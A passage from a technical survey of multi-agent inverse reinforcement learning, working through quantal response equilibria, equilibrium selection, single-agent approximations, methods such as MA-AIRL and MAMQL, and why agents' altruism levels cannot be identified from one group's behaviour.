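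$$\text{stag: } p(4+4\lambda) + (1-p)\,3\lambda, \qquad \text{hare: } 3p + (1-p)(3+3\lambda).$$

In the second expression, a partner who goes for the stag alone gets nothing, so there is nothing for $\lambda$ to multiply. Subtracting gives the advantage of stag, $p(4+4\lambda) - 3$. In a symmetric QRE both hunters choose stag with the same probability, which must satisfy

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,[\,p(4+4\lambda)-3\,])}.$$

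For $\lambda$ above −1 there are no asymmetric solutions to worry about. The more often one hunter chooses stag, the more often the other should. If Ana chose stag more often than Ben, then Ben, who faces the keener partner, would choose it more often than Ana, which is a contradiction. At $\beta = 1$ the solutions are:

| Altruism level $\lambda$ | Probability of stag in each QRE |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 |
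| 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.07, 0.50, 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.21, 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 |

Selfish hunters have one equilibrium, in which they nearly always take the hare. Hunters with an altruism level of $\lambda = 0.5$ have three. All three have the same rewards, altruism and inverse temperature, but the chance that both hunters choose stag in a given round is 0.5 per cent in the first, 25 per cent in the second and 86 per cent in the third. Three equilibria exist for altruism levels from about 0.37 to 1.12.

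The middle equilibrium is unstable. If one hunter's probability of choosing stag rises slightly above 0.5, the other's soft response rises 1.5 times as much, so hunters who keep adjusting to each other move away from the equilibrium. The outer two equilibria are stable, and a group could remain in either.

### When the equilibrium is unique

A general game can have several equilibria even with entropy regularisation, as the table shows, although Villin and Dimitrakakis, as well as Freihaut and Ramponi, state that regularisation makes the equilibrium unique. Regularisation gives each agent a unique best response to any fixed policies of the others, but more than one combination of the hunters' policies can still be mutual best responses.

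Freihaut and Ramponi cite *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) for the claim. That paper proves that a QRE exists in any game, but proves uniqueness only for weighted zero-sum polymatrix games. In these games, the agents play separate two-player games with their neighbours in a network, and a weighted sum of everyone's payoffs is always zero. The stag hunt is not such a game, because both hunters gain from catching a stag.

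Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate their argument with their own stag hunt, in which each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hares and 0 otherwise. They report probabilities of choosing stag of 0.78 and 0.89, which correspond to inverse temperatures $\beta$ of 0.5 and 1. The game has a single QRE at each of these values, but it has three when both hunters have $\beta = 4$, with probabilities of stag of about 0.03, 0.13 and almost 1.

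Villin and Dimitrakakis might seem to escape the counterexample, because they don't let an intrinsic reward depend on both agents' actions. But the stag hunt can be rebuilt within their model by delaying the payments:

1. In the starting state, the hunters choose stag or hare and receive nothing.
2. The next state records both choices. There each hunter receives $4/\gamma$ if both chose stag, $3/\gamma$ if he chose hare, and 0 if he chose stag alone, whatever he does now.
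3. The game then moves to a final state in which nobody receives anything again.

Every reward now depends only on the state and the hunter's own action. Discounting by one step cancels the division by $\gamma$. After the first choice no action matters, so the hunters act at random and collect the same entropy bonus whatever they chose. The advantage of stag in the starting state is again $p(4+4\lambda)-3$, and the game has the same three equilibria at $\lambda = 0.5$.

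The quantal response equilibrium is unique when two agents have exactly opposed interests. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes the regularised game as one quantity that the first player maximises and the second minimises. The entropy terms make this quantity strictly concave in the first player's policy and strictly convex in the second's, so it has only one saddle point. The paper uses the same structure for Markov games. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) extends uniqueness from network zero-sum games to weighted monotone games, a wider class in which agents' incentives, taken together, do not reinforce one another.

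In the altruism model, two agents have opposed interests when both have $\lambda = -1$. In the stag hunt, the advantage of stag is then −3 whatever the other hunter does, so there is only one equilibrium. For games with many steps, Liao and colleagues subtract the opponent's entropy from each player's value, which keeps the regularised game zero-sum. Villin and Dimitrakakis count only the agent's own entropy, so the two values no longer sum to zero and the uniqueness proof does not carry over directly. With three agents, zero-sum rewards do not guarantee a single equilibrium. For example, adding a bystander who has no choices and loses whatever the two hunters gain makes the stag hunt zero-sum but leaves its equilibria unchanged.

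Chen and colleagues give a related condition for the soft-Bellman equilibrium to be unique. A matrix $C$ records how each agent's rewards depend on how often every agent takes each action in each state, and the equilibrium is unique if $C + C^{\top}$ is negative semidefinite. If agents' rewards don't depend on their own frequencies, the diagonal blocks of $C$ are zero, and the condition then forces the effects between any two agents to cancel, so one gains what the other loses from the interaction. The theorem also assumes that each agent controls its own state independently, so it doesn't apply to a kitchen in which Ana can hand Ben a tomato or block his way.

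A low enough $\beta$ also guarantees a single QRE. When one hunter's probability of choosing stag changes, the other's soft response changes by at most $\beta(1+\lambda)$ times as much, for $\lambda$ above −1. If this factor is below 1, successive responses get closer together and can settle at only one point. Altruism makes this condition harder to meet, because altruistic hunters lose more from failing to coordinate. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since selfish hunters have a single QRE until $\beta$ reaches about 3.6. In games with many steps, the range of $\beta$ that guarantees a single QRE tends to be narrower, because a change in Ben's policy can alter Ana's rewards at every later step.

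A game can have multiple QREs even when it has only one Nash equilibrium. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) reports this for games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose an agent gains 4 by defecting against a partner who cooperates, but only 0.1 by defecting against one who defects. Mutual defection is then the only Nash equilibrium. At $\beta = 5$, however, there are three QREs. In one, both agents cooperate 9 per cent of the time. In each of the other two, one agent cooperates 38 per cent of the time and the other almost never does. An observer who saw one of these last two might infer that the agent who cooperates more is kinder, although both have identical preferences.

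### Choosing among equilibria

When there are several equilibria, a candidate reward no longer assigns a single probability to the data. Suppose each hunter chooses stag in 18 rounds out of 20, and the observer knows that $\beta = 1$ and that both have the same $\lambda$. Under the high-stag equilibrium, the best fit is $\lambda = 0.44$. But a program might start from selfish hunters, raise $\lambda$ gradually, and begin each search for an equilibrium at the last one it found. It would then stay with the low-stag equilibrium, where choosing stag 18 times out of 20 is extremely unlikely, until that equilibrium vanishes. Its estimate of $\lambda$ would be just above 1.12, more than twice the first estimate.

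A modeller can fix a *selection rule* in advance. McKelvey and Palfrey's rule starts at $\beta = 0$, where random choice is the only equilibrium, and follows the path of equilibria as $\beta$ increases. In almost every game, this path leads to a single Nash equilibrium. *Quantal response equilibria*, a guide to the game theory program Gambit, describes software that follows such a path. In games with several moves, the number of complete strategies grows exponentially, so *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a more compact way to follow a variant of the path.

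In the stag hunt, the path starts with both hunters choosing at random, and at that point the advantage of stag is $2\lambda - 1$. The path therefore leads to the low-stag equilibrium if $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and to the high-stag one if $\lambda$ is above 0.5. At $\beta = 1$, the predicted probability of stag jumps from 0.07 to 0.93 as $\lambda$ passes 0.5, which makes the likelihood jump too. The hunters who chose stag 18 times out of 20 would get an estimate just above 0.5, because the rule excludes the high-stag equilibrium at $\lambda = 0.44$.

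Other selection rules can pick a different equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends selection rules from one-shot games to games with states by using Q-values as the payoffs. Log-linear learning, one of the learning rules it covers, would also favour stag only when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. Others select Pareto-optimal equilibria, which here means stag even for selfish hunters, since 4 each is better than 3 each. Choosing a rule therefore means assuming something about how the agents came to coordinate, and that assumption cannot be justified from the rewards. Leonardos and Piliouras show that the equilibrium learning agents reach can depend on their whole history of exploration. Two groups with the same preferences and the same $\beta$ today may be in different equilibria because one explored more early on.

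A *mixture* avoids committing to one equilibrium. The observer finds all the QREs for a candidate reward, gives each a weight $w_k$, and adds up the likelihoods:

$$P(D\mid r,\lambda,\beta) = \sum_k w_k\,P(D\mid \pi^{(k)}).$$

If each group stays in one equilibrium, the sum should be applied to the group's whole record. Mixing separately at every choice with equal weights would give hunters with $\lambda = 0.5$ an average probability of 0.5 of choosing stag, which matches neither stable equilibrium. The weights are additional unknowns. Finding every equilibrium is feasible in a stag hunt but usually not in a game with thousands of states.

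The third option is to *condition on observed play*. The observer estimates each agent's policy from the data and asks which rewards make it a soft response to the others' estimated policies. Nobody has to solve for an equilibrium, so it doesn't matter how many there are. Liao and colleagues estimate rewards in two steps along these lines, starting from the observed frequencies of actions. In the stag hunt, taking the logarithm of the odds gives

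$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,[\,p(4+4\lambda)-3\,].$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, the left side is 2.20 and $\lambda$ is 0.44, the same value as under the high-stag equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis's second method also works from observed policies, scoring a candidate reward by how far those policies are from soft responses. Every QRE gets a perfect score, so this method works even if the QRE isn't unique. Their first method relies on their uniqueness claim because it evaluates the demonstrations under a single QRE for each candidate reward.

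Conditioning on observed play still leaves the estimate uncertain when data are limited. If each hunter chooses stag in 2 rounds out of 20, the formula gives $\lambda = 1.0$, but if each chooses it in only 1, the formula gives $\lambda = -0.72$. Hunters who expect each other to take the hare have little reason to go for the stag whatever their altruism level, so a difference of one round can change the estimate from altruistic to hostile.

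## What changes if each agent is modelled alone with a Boltzmann policy?

If an observer conditions on how the other agents actually play, each agent's problem looks much like the single-agent one. Researchers have used several versions of this simplification, all called "single-agent". The differences between these versions matter most when an agent gets a new partner.

### Three ways to leave the others out

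The crudest single-agent model ignores the other agents. In the earlier example, a passed tomato is worth 2 to Ana if Ben takes it, but he takes only three in ten. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 to her on average, while chopping is worth 1, so at $\beta = 1$ she passes 40 per cent of the time. An observer who knows what chopping is worth to her, but assumes that every passed tomato gets used, will conclude from this rate that a used tomato is worth 0.6 to her instead of 2.

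A more careful observer counts how often Ben takes the tomato and treats that frequency as a fixed property of the kitchen, like the chance that a burner fails to light. If a used tomato is worth $x$ to Ana, then $0.3x - 1 = -0.4$, which gives the correct answer, $x = 2$. In this *fixed-partner model*, Ben affects what happens but does not react. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, consider such a model reasonable for a stock market with many traders, whose actions partly cancel out, but not for one that a few traders dominate.

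*Decomposition* applies the fixed-partner model to each agent in turn. The observer infers Ana's reward while holding Ben's policy fixed, then Ben's reward while holding Ana's policy fixed, and combines the results.

### When the partners stay the same

For fixed policies of the others, agent $i$ faces the induced dynamics and an average reward:

$$T^{\pi_{-i}}(s'\mid s,a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a}), \qquad R_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s,a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}\mid s)\,R_i(s,\mathbf{a}).$$

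These define an ordinary single-agent problem. In a QRE, the agent's averaged Q-values satisfy

$$\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i) = R_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s,a_i) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T^{\pi_{-i}}(s'\mid s,a_i)\,V_i(s'), \qquad V_i(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_b \exp(\beta\,\bar{Q}_i(s,b)).$$

Inserting the Boltzmann formula into the regularised value gives the second equation. Together, the two equations describe the optimal entropy-regularised policy for an agent acting alone in this environment. Each agent's QRE policy is therefore exactly the Boltzmann policy of the decision process its partners induce, if that Boltzmann policy also counts the entropy bonus on future steps.

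With unlimited data, the observer knows every agent's policy and can check each agent's soft response separately. The fixed-partner model can therefore fit an agent's behaviour as well as the full equilibrium model does.

### When a partner changes

In the stag hunt at $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, there is an equilibrium where each hunter chooses stag 93 per cent of the time. An observer who ignores the partner infers a fixed preference for stag equal to the log-odds, $\log(0.929/0.071) = 2.58$, and so predicts stag 93 per cent of the time with any partner.

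The true advantage of stag is $6p - 3$, where $p$ is the probability that the partner chooses stag. If the new partner chooses stag only 7 per cent of the time, as hunters with the same preferences do in the low-stag equilibrium, the advantage becomes −2.58 and the hunter's soft response is to choose stag 7 per cent of the time. The model fitted the original data perfectly, but its prediction here is wrong by 86 percentage points.

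Knowing the first partner's policy doesn't fix this by itself. Let $x$ be the advantage of stag when the partner chooses stag, and $y$ the advantage when the partner chooses hare. The first partnership reveals only that $0.929x + 0.071y = 2.58$, and many pairs of values satisfy this:

| Advantage if partner chooses stag ($x$) | Advantage if partner chooses hare ($y$) | Predicted stag with the new partner |
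|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.58 | 93% |
| 2.77 | 0 | 55% |
| 3 | −3 | 7% |

The last row is the true one. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this for firms and other players in games with states. If a rival's policy is treated as part of the environment, only payoffs averaged over that policy can be recovered. When payoffs can depend freely on the state and on both players' actions, identifying them requires at least three different rival policies and a second set of transition probabilities, even in a game with two states and two actions per player.

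In the stag hunt, observing the agent with a second partner is enough to find both $x$ and $y$ if the two partners behave differently. Suppose the observer knows the partners' policies and watches 1,000 rounds with each. If one partner chooses stag 93 per cent of the time and the other 7 per cent, the estimate of $x - y$ is 6 with a standard error of about 0.2. If the rates are 93 and 92 per cent, the standard error is about 17. Liu and Lin show that when a payoff depends on one rival at a time, cutting the variation in rivals' policies to a tenth requires about a hundred times as much data.

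They illustrate the problem with American and Southwest Airlines' decisions about which US routes to fly. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the 2,204 route-quarters they examined, which left few without Southwest for comparison. Even for the best-measured effect of the rival on payoffs, the interval was 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much data.

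An observer who knows the form of the reward may not need a second partner. If the observer knows the hunters' intrinsic payoffs, then $x = 1 + 4\lambda$ and $y = -3$, so they can infer $\lambda = 0.5$ from the first partnership alone and make the correct prediction for the new partner.

*Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) found the same in simulated first-price auctions with four bidders. The researchers inferred one bidder's reward, then lowered the other bidders' average valuations by 1 and let everyone adapt. A bidder with the true reward earned 0.464 in the new auction. A bidder with a reward inferred using a flexible neural network earned 0.366, about the same as one that kept its old bidding strategy (0.386). When the researchers assumed the rules of the auction and inferred only the item's value to the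 bidder, the bidder earned 0.458.

### When data are scarce

An equilibrium model can extract more information from a short record because it uses Ben's reward to help predict his policy. Suppose Ana and Ben hunt together for $N$ rounds in the high-stag equilibrium. The observer knows the payoffs, $\beta$ and Ben's altruism level, and wants to estimate Ana's.

The fixed-partner model uses the observed frequencies of both hunters. The variance of its estimate is about $1.27/N$, of which $1.10/N$ comes from sampling error in Ana's choices and $0.17/N$ from sampling error in Ben's. In the equilibrium model, a small rise in Ana's $\lambda$ increases her probability of choosing stag at a rate of 0.289 and Ben's at a rate of 0.114, because he responds to her. Both changes are informative, and the variance falls to

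$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{0.929\times0.071}{0.289^2+0.114^2} \approx \frac{0.68}{N}.$$

After 100 rounds the standard error is about 0.11 for the fixed-partner model and 0.08 for the equilibrium model, so the fixed-partner model needs almost twice as many rounds for the same precision. The equilibrium model's advantage depends on the hunters being in equilibrium and on the observer picking the right equilibrium.

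In games with many steps, the observer may have hardly seen Ben act in some states. Fu and colleagues bound how much errors in the partners' estimated policies can distort an agent's return. The bound is proportional to the number of agents and to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100, while the largest possible return grows only tenfold. This is a worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller.

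Joint estimation has an advantage in zero-sum games because a single reward function, with its sign reversed for one player, describes both players. Liao and colleagues recover the whole set of rewards that fit an observed QRE in such games. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, in which case the reward is unique exactly when the QRE satisfies a rank condition. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) extends this work to an unknown $\beta$, estimating it together with the rewards after a normalisation.

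### When Ana's reward contains Ben's

Under Villin and Dimitrakakis's altruism model, the average reward in agent $i$'s single-agent problem is

$$R_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s,a_i) = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\bar{r}_k(s), \qquad \bar{r}_k(s) = \sum_{a_k}\pi_k(a_k\mid s)\,r_k(s,a_k).$$

The second term depends on the state but not on agent $i$'s own action. If Ana cares about Ben and Ben enjoys chopping, a single-agent method will infer that Ana likes states in which Ben has something to chop. That is true of her effective reward, but the method will attribute it to what she wants for herself.

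Decomposition has the same problem for both cooks. At best it returns their effective rewards, $R_A = r_A + \lambda_A r_B$ and $R_B = r_B + \lambda_B r_A$. If the observer also knew the altruism levels, solving the two equations would give

$$r_A = \frac{R_A - \lambda_A R_B}{1-\lambda_A\lambda_B},$$

provided that $\lambda_A\lambda_B \neq 1$. Even then, Ana's intrinsic reward depends on the estimate for Ben. With both levels at 0.5, an error of 0.3 in $R_B$ shifts $r_A$ by 0.2. When the altruism levels are unknown too, the observer has to estimate the cooks' rewards and altruism levels jointly.

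### Earlier methods

Fu and colleagues turned decomposition into a general procedure that first estimates every agent's policy by copying its recorded behaviour. For each agent, the procedure then holds the other policies fixed and runs a standard single-agent method. They prove that the observed behaviour is an approximate Nash equilibrium under the learned rewards. In a simulated chase game, where one agent tries to reach a landmark and another blocks it, no agent could gain more than about 0.07 by deviating from the learned behaviour, compared with about 41 for random behaviour. However, the agent trying to reach the landmark had a return of −6.5, well below the −3.8 in the demonstrations.

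They also show that the rewards can be misleading, using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach an intersection. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If they crash, both lose 10. In the demonstration, the first driver always swerves and the second always goes straight. The method learned that each driver prefers their own action by a margin of 0.5, so the inferred game contained no conflict between them. If the second driver started to swerve, the first should go straight, but the first driver would keep swerving under the learned reward. Altruism would be lost in the same way, because a driver who swerved out of kindness would seem to like swerving.

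Lin and colleagues instead compared five assumptions about how two agents settle on their policies. The agents might maximise their total reward, or they might play the Nash or correlated equilibrium with the highest total. A correlated equilibrium lets the agents coordinate through a shared signal. They might also play one of two special Nash equilibria. In a *coordination equilibrium*, both agents get the most they can, as when two hunters catch a stag. In an *adversarial equilibrium*, a change in either agent's policy cannot hurt the other. Lin and colleagues hold that the observer cannot infer the right assumption from the agents' behaviour, and so has to know it already.

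Four of the assumptions were tested in grid games where two agents walk home. In the first game, the method that made the right assumption had a reward error of at most 0.026, while a single-agent method had errors between 0.27 and 0.41 for the three equilibrium assumptions. The comparison favoured the matching methods because they were given how the agents had settled on their policies, and the single-agent method could not represent rewards that depend on the other agent's action. When the agents maximised their total reward, however, the single-agent error was only 0.061, compared with 0.104 for a multi-agent method that wrongly assumed an ordinary Nash equilibrium, so modelling the other agent can increase the error if the model is wrong.

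The choice of assumption also determines whether a method attributes altruism to the agents' rewards or to their joint strategy. Two agents who maximise their total reward behave as if both had $\lambda = 1$, but Lin and colleagues' method attributes this to their joint strategy and leaves their rewards selfish. The behaviour constrains only the sum $r_1 + r_2$, so the prior alone determines how that sum is divided between the agents. A method that assumed Nash equilibrium would instead include the concern for the partner in each agent's own reward.

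### Pseudolikelihood

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the MA-AIRL method, uses a different equilibrium. It is defined by a hypothetical process in which the agents take turns revising their actions before they act. Each picks a new action with Boltzmann probabilities, given the others' current choices. If they keep doing this, the frequencies of the joint actions converge to a single distribution, the *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium*. In games with many steps, the construction works backwards from the last step.

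This distribution is unique for given rewards, but it makes the agents' actions depend on each other. In the stag hunt at $\lambda = 0.5$, a hunter picks stag 95 per cent of the time if the other's current choice is stag, and 5 per cent if it is hare. In the long run, both choose stag 47.6 per cent of the time, both choose hare 47.6 per cent, and they differ the other 4.7 per cent. In the high-stag QRE, where they choose independently, they differ in 13 per cent of rounds.

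The joint distribution usually has no simple formula, so MA-AIRL replaces its likelihood with a *pseudolikelihood*, the product of each agent's action probability given what the others did:

$$\prod_t\prod_i \pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid \mathbf{a}_{-i,t},s_t).$$

Each factor is a Boltzmann formula for one agent. If the demonstrations really come from this equilibrium, the estimate approaches the one from the full likelihood as the data grow. In practice, MA-AIRL repeats three steps:

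1. It runs the current policies to generate new behaviour.
2. For each agent, it trains a classifier to distinguish demonstrated from generated behaviour. The classifier contains a reward estimate and a separate term for potential shaping, which is meant to keep such shaping out of the reward.
3. It uses reinforcement learning to make the policies harder to distinguish from the demonstrations.

The pseudolikelihood fails on the partner swap if the hunters choose independently. In the high-stag QRE, a hunter's log-odds of choosing stag are 2.58 whether the partner chose stag or hare in that round. With unlimited data, maximising the pseudolikelihood therefore gives $x = y = 2.58$, the same fixed preference that a model ignoring the partner would give.

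In simulations with 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each, the rewards MA-AIRL learned had a correlation of 0.88 with the true rewards when three agents cooperated to reach three landmarks. The average correlation was 0.69 when two agents competed. The cooperating agents all had the same reward, so the cooperative test could not show whether the method separates an agent's own wants from its concern for others. MA-AIRL has no altruism term, so any such concern becomes part of the reward it learns for that agent.

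### Marginal Q-learning

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, return to averaging over the others' policies. Their method, MAMQL, gives each agent a *marginalised critic*, a neural network that estimates $\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i)$ directly, and a Boltzmann policy based on it. For fixed partners, the right critic is the solution to the single-agent problem they induce. MAMQL can therefore borrow its training rule from IQ-Learn, a single-agent method that learns Q-values from demonstrations and works out the rewards from them. Training repeats these steps:

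1. Run the current policies and record the results.
2. Adjust each critic so that the implied reward, $\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_i(s')]$, is high for demonstrated actions, while keeping the value of the starting state low. A penalty stops the rewards from growing without limit.
3. Fit a reward for joint actions whose average over the others' policies matches the implied reward.

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three simulated settings. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour, worth 1 each, and purple gems, worth six times as much, which they can only collect together. In Overcooked, two cooks make onion soup. In Highway, four cars cross an intersection without traffic lights. The demonstrations came from trained programs and contained 20,000, 2,000 and 70,000 steps respectively. These are the average returns over 1,000 test episodes:

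| Method | Gems (per agent) | Overcooked | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn with joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn for each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Copying actions | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL also needed fewer training episodes than IQ-Learn with joint actions (4,000 to 13,000 versus 31,000 to 45,000). In Overcooked, though, it reached only about half of the demonstrators' return.

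The failure of separate IQ-Learn in Overcooked doesn't contradict the result for unlimited data, which assumes that the observer knows the partners' true policies. During training, an agent may instead face imperfect, changing copies of its partners, which is one likely reason for the failure.

These returns measure how well the agents reproduce the demonstrated teamwork, but not whether the method recovers their motives. In Overcooked, both cooks get the reward whenever either delivers soup, so a selfish cook and a kind one want the same thing. In Gems, if the red agent had an altruism level of 0.5, a purple gem would have an effective reward of $6 + 0.5 \times 6 = 9$ for it, and each gem the blue agent collected alone would be worth 0.5. MAMQL has no separate term for altruism, so even with a perfect fit, these values would appear as the red agent's own reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis later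 added the altruism formula to both MAMQL and MA-AIRL, but with demonstrations from a single group in randomly generated games, neither method recovered the altruism levels well.

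## What can the behaviour of a single group reveal?

With unlimited demonstrations from one group, an observer would know exactly how often each agent takes each action in each state. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, this would not determine an agent's altruism level, or even whether the agent is kind, selfish or hostile. The altruism level is therefore not *identifiable* from one group, even if every assumption of the model holds. A better algorithm cannot solve this problem, but further assumptions sometimes can.

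### Where altruism enters a policy

In a QRE, an agent's regularised value $V_i(s)$ is the logarithm of the denominator of its policy, divided by $\beta$. Taking the logarithm of the policy itself and dividing by $\beta$ therefore gives $\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i) - V_i(s)$. Villin and Dimitrakakis write out $\bar{Q}_i$ to get

$$\frac{\log \pi_i(a_i\mid s)}{\beta} = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\bar{r}_k(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_i(s')\mid s,a_i] - V_i(s).$$

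As before, $\bar{r}_k(s)$ is agent $k$'s average intrinsic reward in state $s$, and the next state $s'$ follows the induced dynamics. An observer who knows $\beta$ and the transitions knows the left side and the probabilities used in the expectation, but not the rewards, the altruism level or the values.

The altruism term is the same for all of Ana's actions in a given state, so it adds that same amount to $V_i(s)$ and the two cancel. Her concern for Ben can therefore affect her choices only through $V_i(s')$, the value of the states her actions lead to.

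Altruism affects behaviour sooner when payoffs depend on the joint action. In the one-round stag hunt, a hunter's choice changes the partner's payoff at once, so an observer who knows the payoffs and $\beta$ can infer $\lambda$ from how often the hunter chooses stag. Experimental economists are in a similar position because they set the payoffs in money. If the payoffs are unknown, inferring $\lambda$ is no easier in such games. A hunter with $\lambda = 0.5$ behaves exactly like a selfish one who gets 6 when both choose stag, 4.5 when both choose hare, 3 for choosing hare while the other chooses stag, and 1.5 for choosing stag while the other chooses hare.

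### One record, four motives

Suppose that at every step Ana either passes Ben a tomato or keeps it. If she passes it, Ben starts the next step with a tomato; otherwise he starts without one. Ben is selfish, has no choices to make, and gets a reward of 1 in every step he starts with a tomato. Let $p$ be Ana's own reward for passing rather than keeping, and $g$ her own reward for each step Ben starts with a tomato.

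Ana has the same options whether or not Ben has a tomato, so his having one is worth $g+\lambda$ to her. The advantage of passing is therefore $p + \gamma(g+\lambda)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 2$, each of the following versions of Ana has an advantage of 0.5 and passes 73 per cent of the time:

| Ana's motive | Reward for passing ($p$) | Own reward when Ben has a tomato ($g$) | Altruism level ($\lambda$) |
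|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | −0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Selfish | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Hostile | −0.4 | 2 | −1 |
| Warm glow | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The kind Ana dislikes passing but wants Ben to do well. The selfish Ana wants Ben to have tomatoes for her own reasons, perhaps because the soup goes out sooner. The hostile Ana has twice as much to gain from the soup and resents that Ben gains too. The last Ana simply enjoys passing.

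All four motives give the same probabilities in every state, so no record of this pair can be evidence for one over the others. The probabilities would differ under other conditions. For example, with a new partner who gets nothing from tomatoes, a kind Ana would pass 31 per cent of the time and a hostile Ana 94 per cent. Calling Ana kind is therefore a claim about what she would do in situations the record doesn't cover, and an observer who makes it from one partnership is relying on a guess about what she wants for herself.

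### Why every altruism level fits

The same construction works in any game with two agents. If both agents are selfish and the first has intrinsic reward $r_1(s,a_1)$, it behaves exactly like an agent with an altruism level of 1 and intrinsic reward $r_1(s,a_1) - \bar{r}_2(s)$. The altruism term in the log-policy equation adds $\bar{r}_2(s)$ back, so the old policy and values still satisfy the equation.

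If the partner cares about the first agent, changing $r_1$ also changes what the partner acts on, and $r_2$ has to change as well. Raise $\lambda_1$ by $\delta$, add $x_1(s)$ to $r_1$ and add $x_2(s)$ to $r_2$. Both agents' average effective rewards stay the same if

$$x_1 + (\lambda_1+\delta)\,x_2 + \delta\,\bar{r}_2 = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_2 + \lambda_2 x_1 = 0.$$

The second condition gives $x_2 = -\lambda_2 x_1$. Substituting this into the first gives

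$$x_1(s) = \frac{-\delta\,\bar{r}_2(s)}{1-(\lambda_1+\delta)\lambda_2},$$

provided that the denominator is not zero. Each agent then faces the same single-agent problem as before, so the observed policies are still a QRE. Repeating the step for the second agent changes $\lambda_2$. One pair's behaviour therefore fits any two altruism levels whose product is not 1.

A mistake about one agent's character also distorts the estimate of what the other wants. Suppose Ana is kind, with $\lambda_1 = 1$, and Ben has an altruism level of 0.5. If an observer assumes Ana is selfish, then $\delta = -1$, so $x_1 = \bar{r}_2$ and $x_2 = -0.5\,\bar{r}_2$. In steps that Ben starts with a tomato, this adds 1 to the estimate of Ana's intrinsic reward and lowers the estimate of Ben's from 1 to 0.5. The observer would conclude that half of Ben's pleasure in tomatoes is pleasure on Ana's behalf.

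### Potential shaping

Knowing the altruism levels would not determine the rewards either. *Potential shaping* takes any function $\phi$ of the state and adds $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s')\mid s,a] - \phi(s)$ to an agent's reward. The agent gains $\phi$ on entering a state and loses it on leaving. With discounting, these amounts cancel along any path except for $-\phi(s_0)$ at the start, which no action can change. Villin and Dimitrakakis credit the result to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). In the kitchen, shaping turns the selfish Ana's reward into that of the Ana with a warm glow. If $\phi$ is 1 when Ben has a tomato and 0 otherwise, the reward for passing rises by 0.9 and the reward for each step that Ben starts with a tomato falls by 1.

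Economists face the same ambiguity when they infer a firm's profits from its decisions. Liu and Lin describe it as a subsidy whose effect on the value of future states offsets its effect on current profit. They trace the study of what choice probabilities reveal about current payoffs to Rust (1987), Hotz and Miller (1993), and Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

For a selfish agent, shaping is the only ambiguity left once $\beta$ is known. Suppose that rewards $r$ and $\tilde{r}$ give the same policy, with values $V$ and $\tilde{V}$. Subtracting one log-policy equation from the other gives

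$$\tilde{r}(s,a) - r(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')-\tilde{V}(s')\mid s,a] - \big(V(s)-\tilde{V}(s)\big),$$

which is potential shaping with $\phi = V - \tilde{V}$. Conversely, shaping a reward by $\phi$ replaces $V$ with $V-\phi$ and leaves the policy unchanged.

Villin and Dimitrakakis's Proposition 1 extends this to altruistic agents. It states that if the observer sees one QRE and knows all the altruism levels, the intrinsic rewards are identifiable up to potential shaping. This is exact only for selfish agents. The argument above applies to each agent's average effective reward, which contains the others' intrinsic rewards too. The proof by Villin and Dimitrakakis shapes all the intrinsic rewards at once, and for two agents it leaves behind the term

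$$\lambda_1\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_2(s')\mid s] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_2(s')\mid s,a_1]\big).$$

This term generally varies with the first agent's action, so it changes that agent's policy unless $\lambda_1 = 0$.

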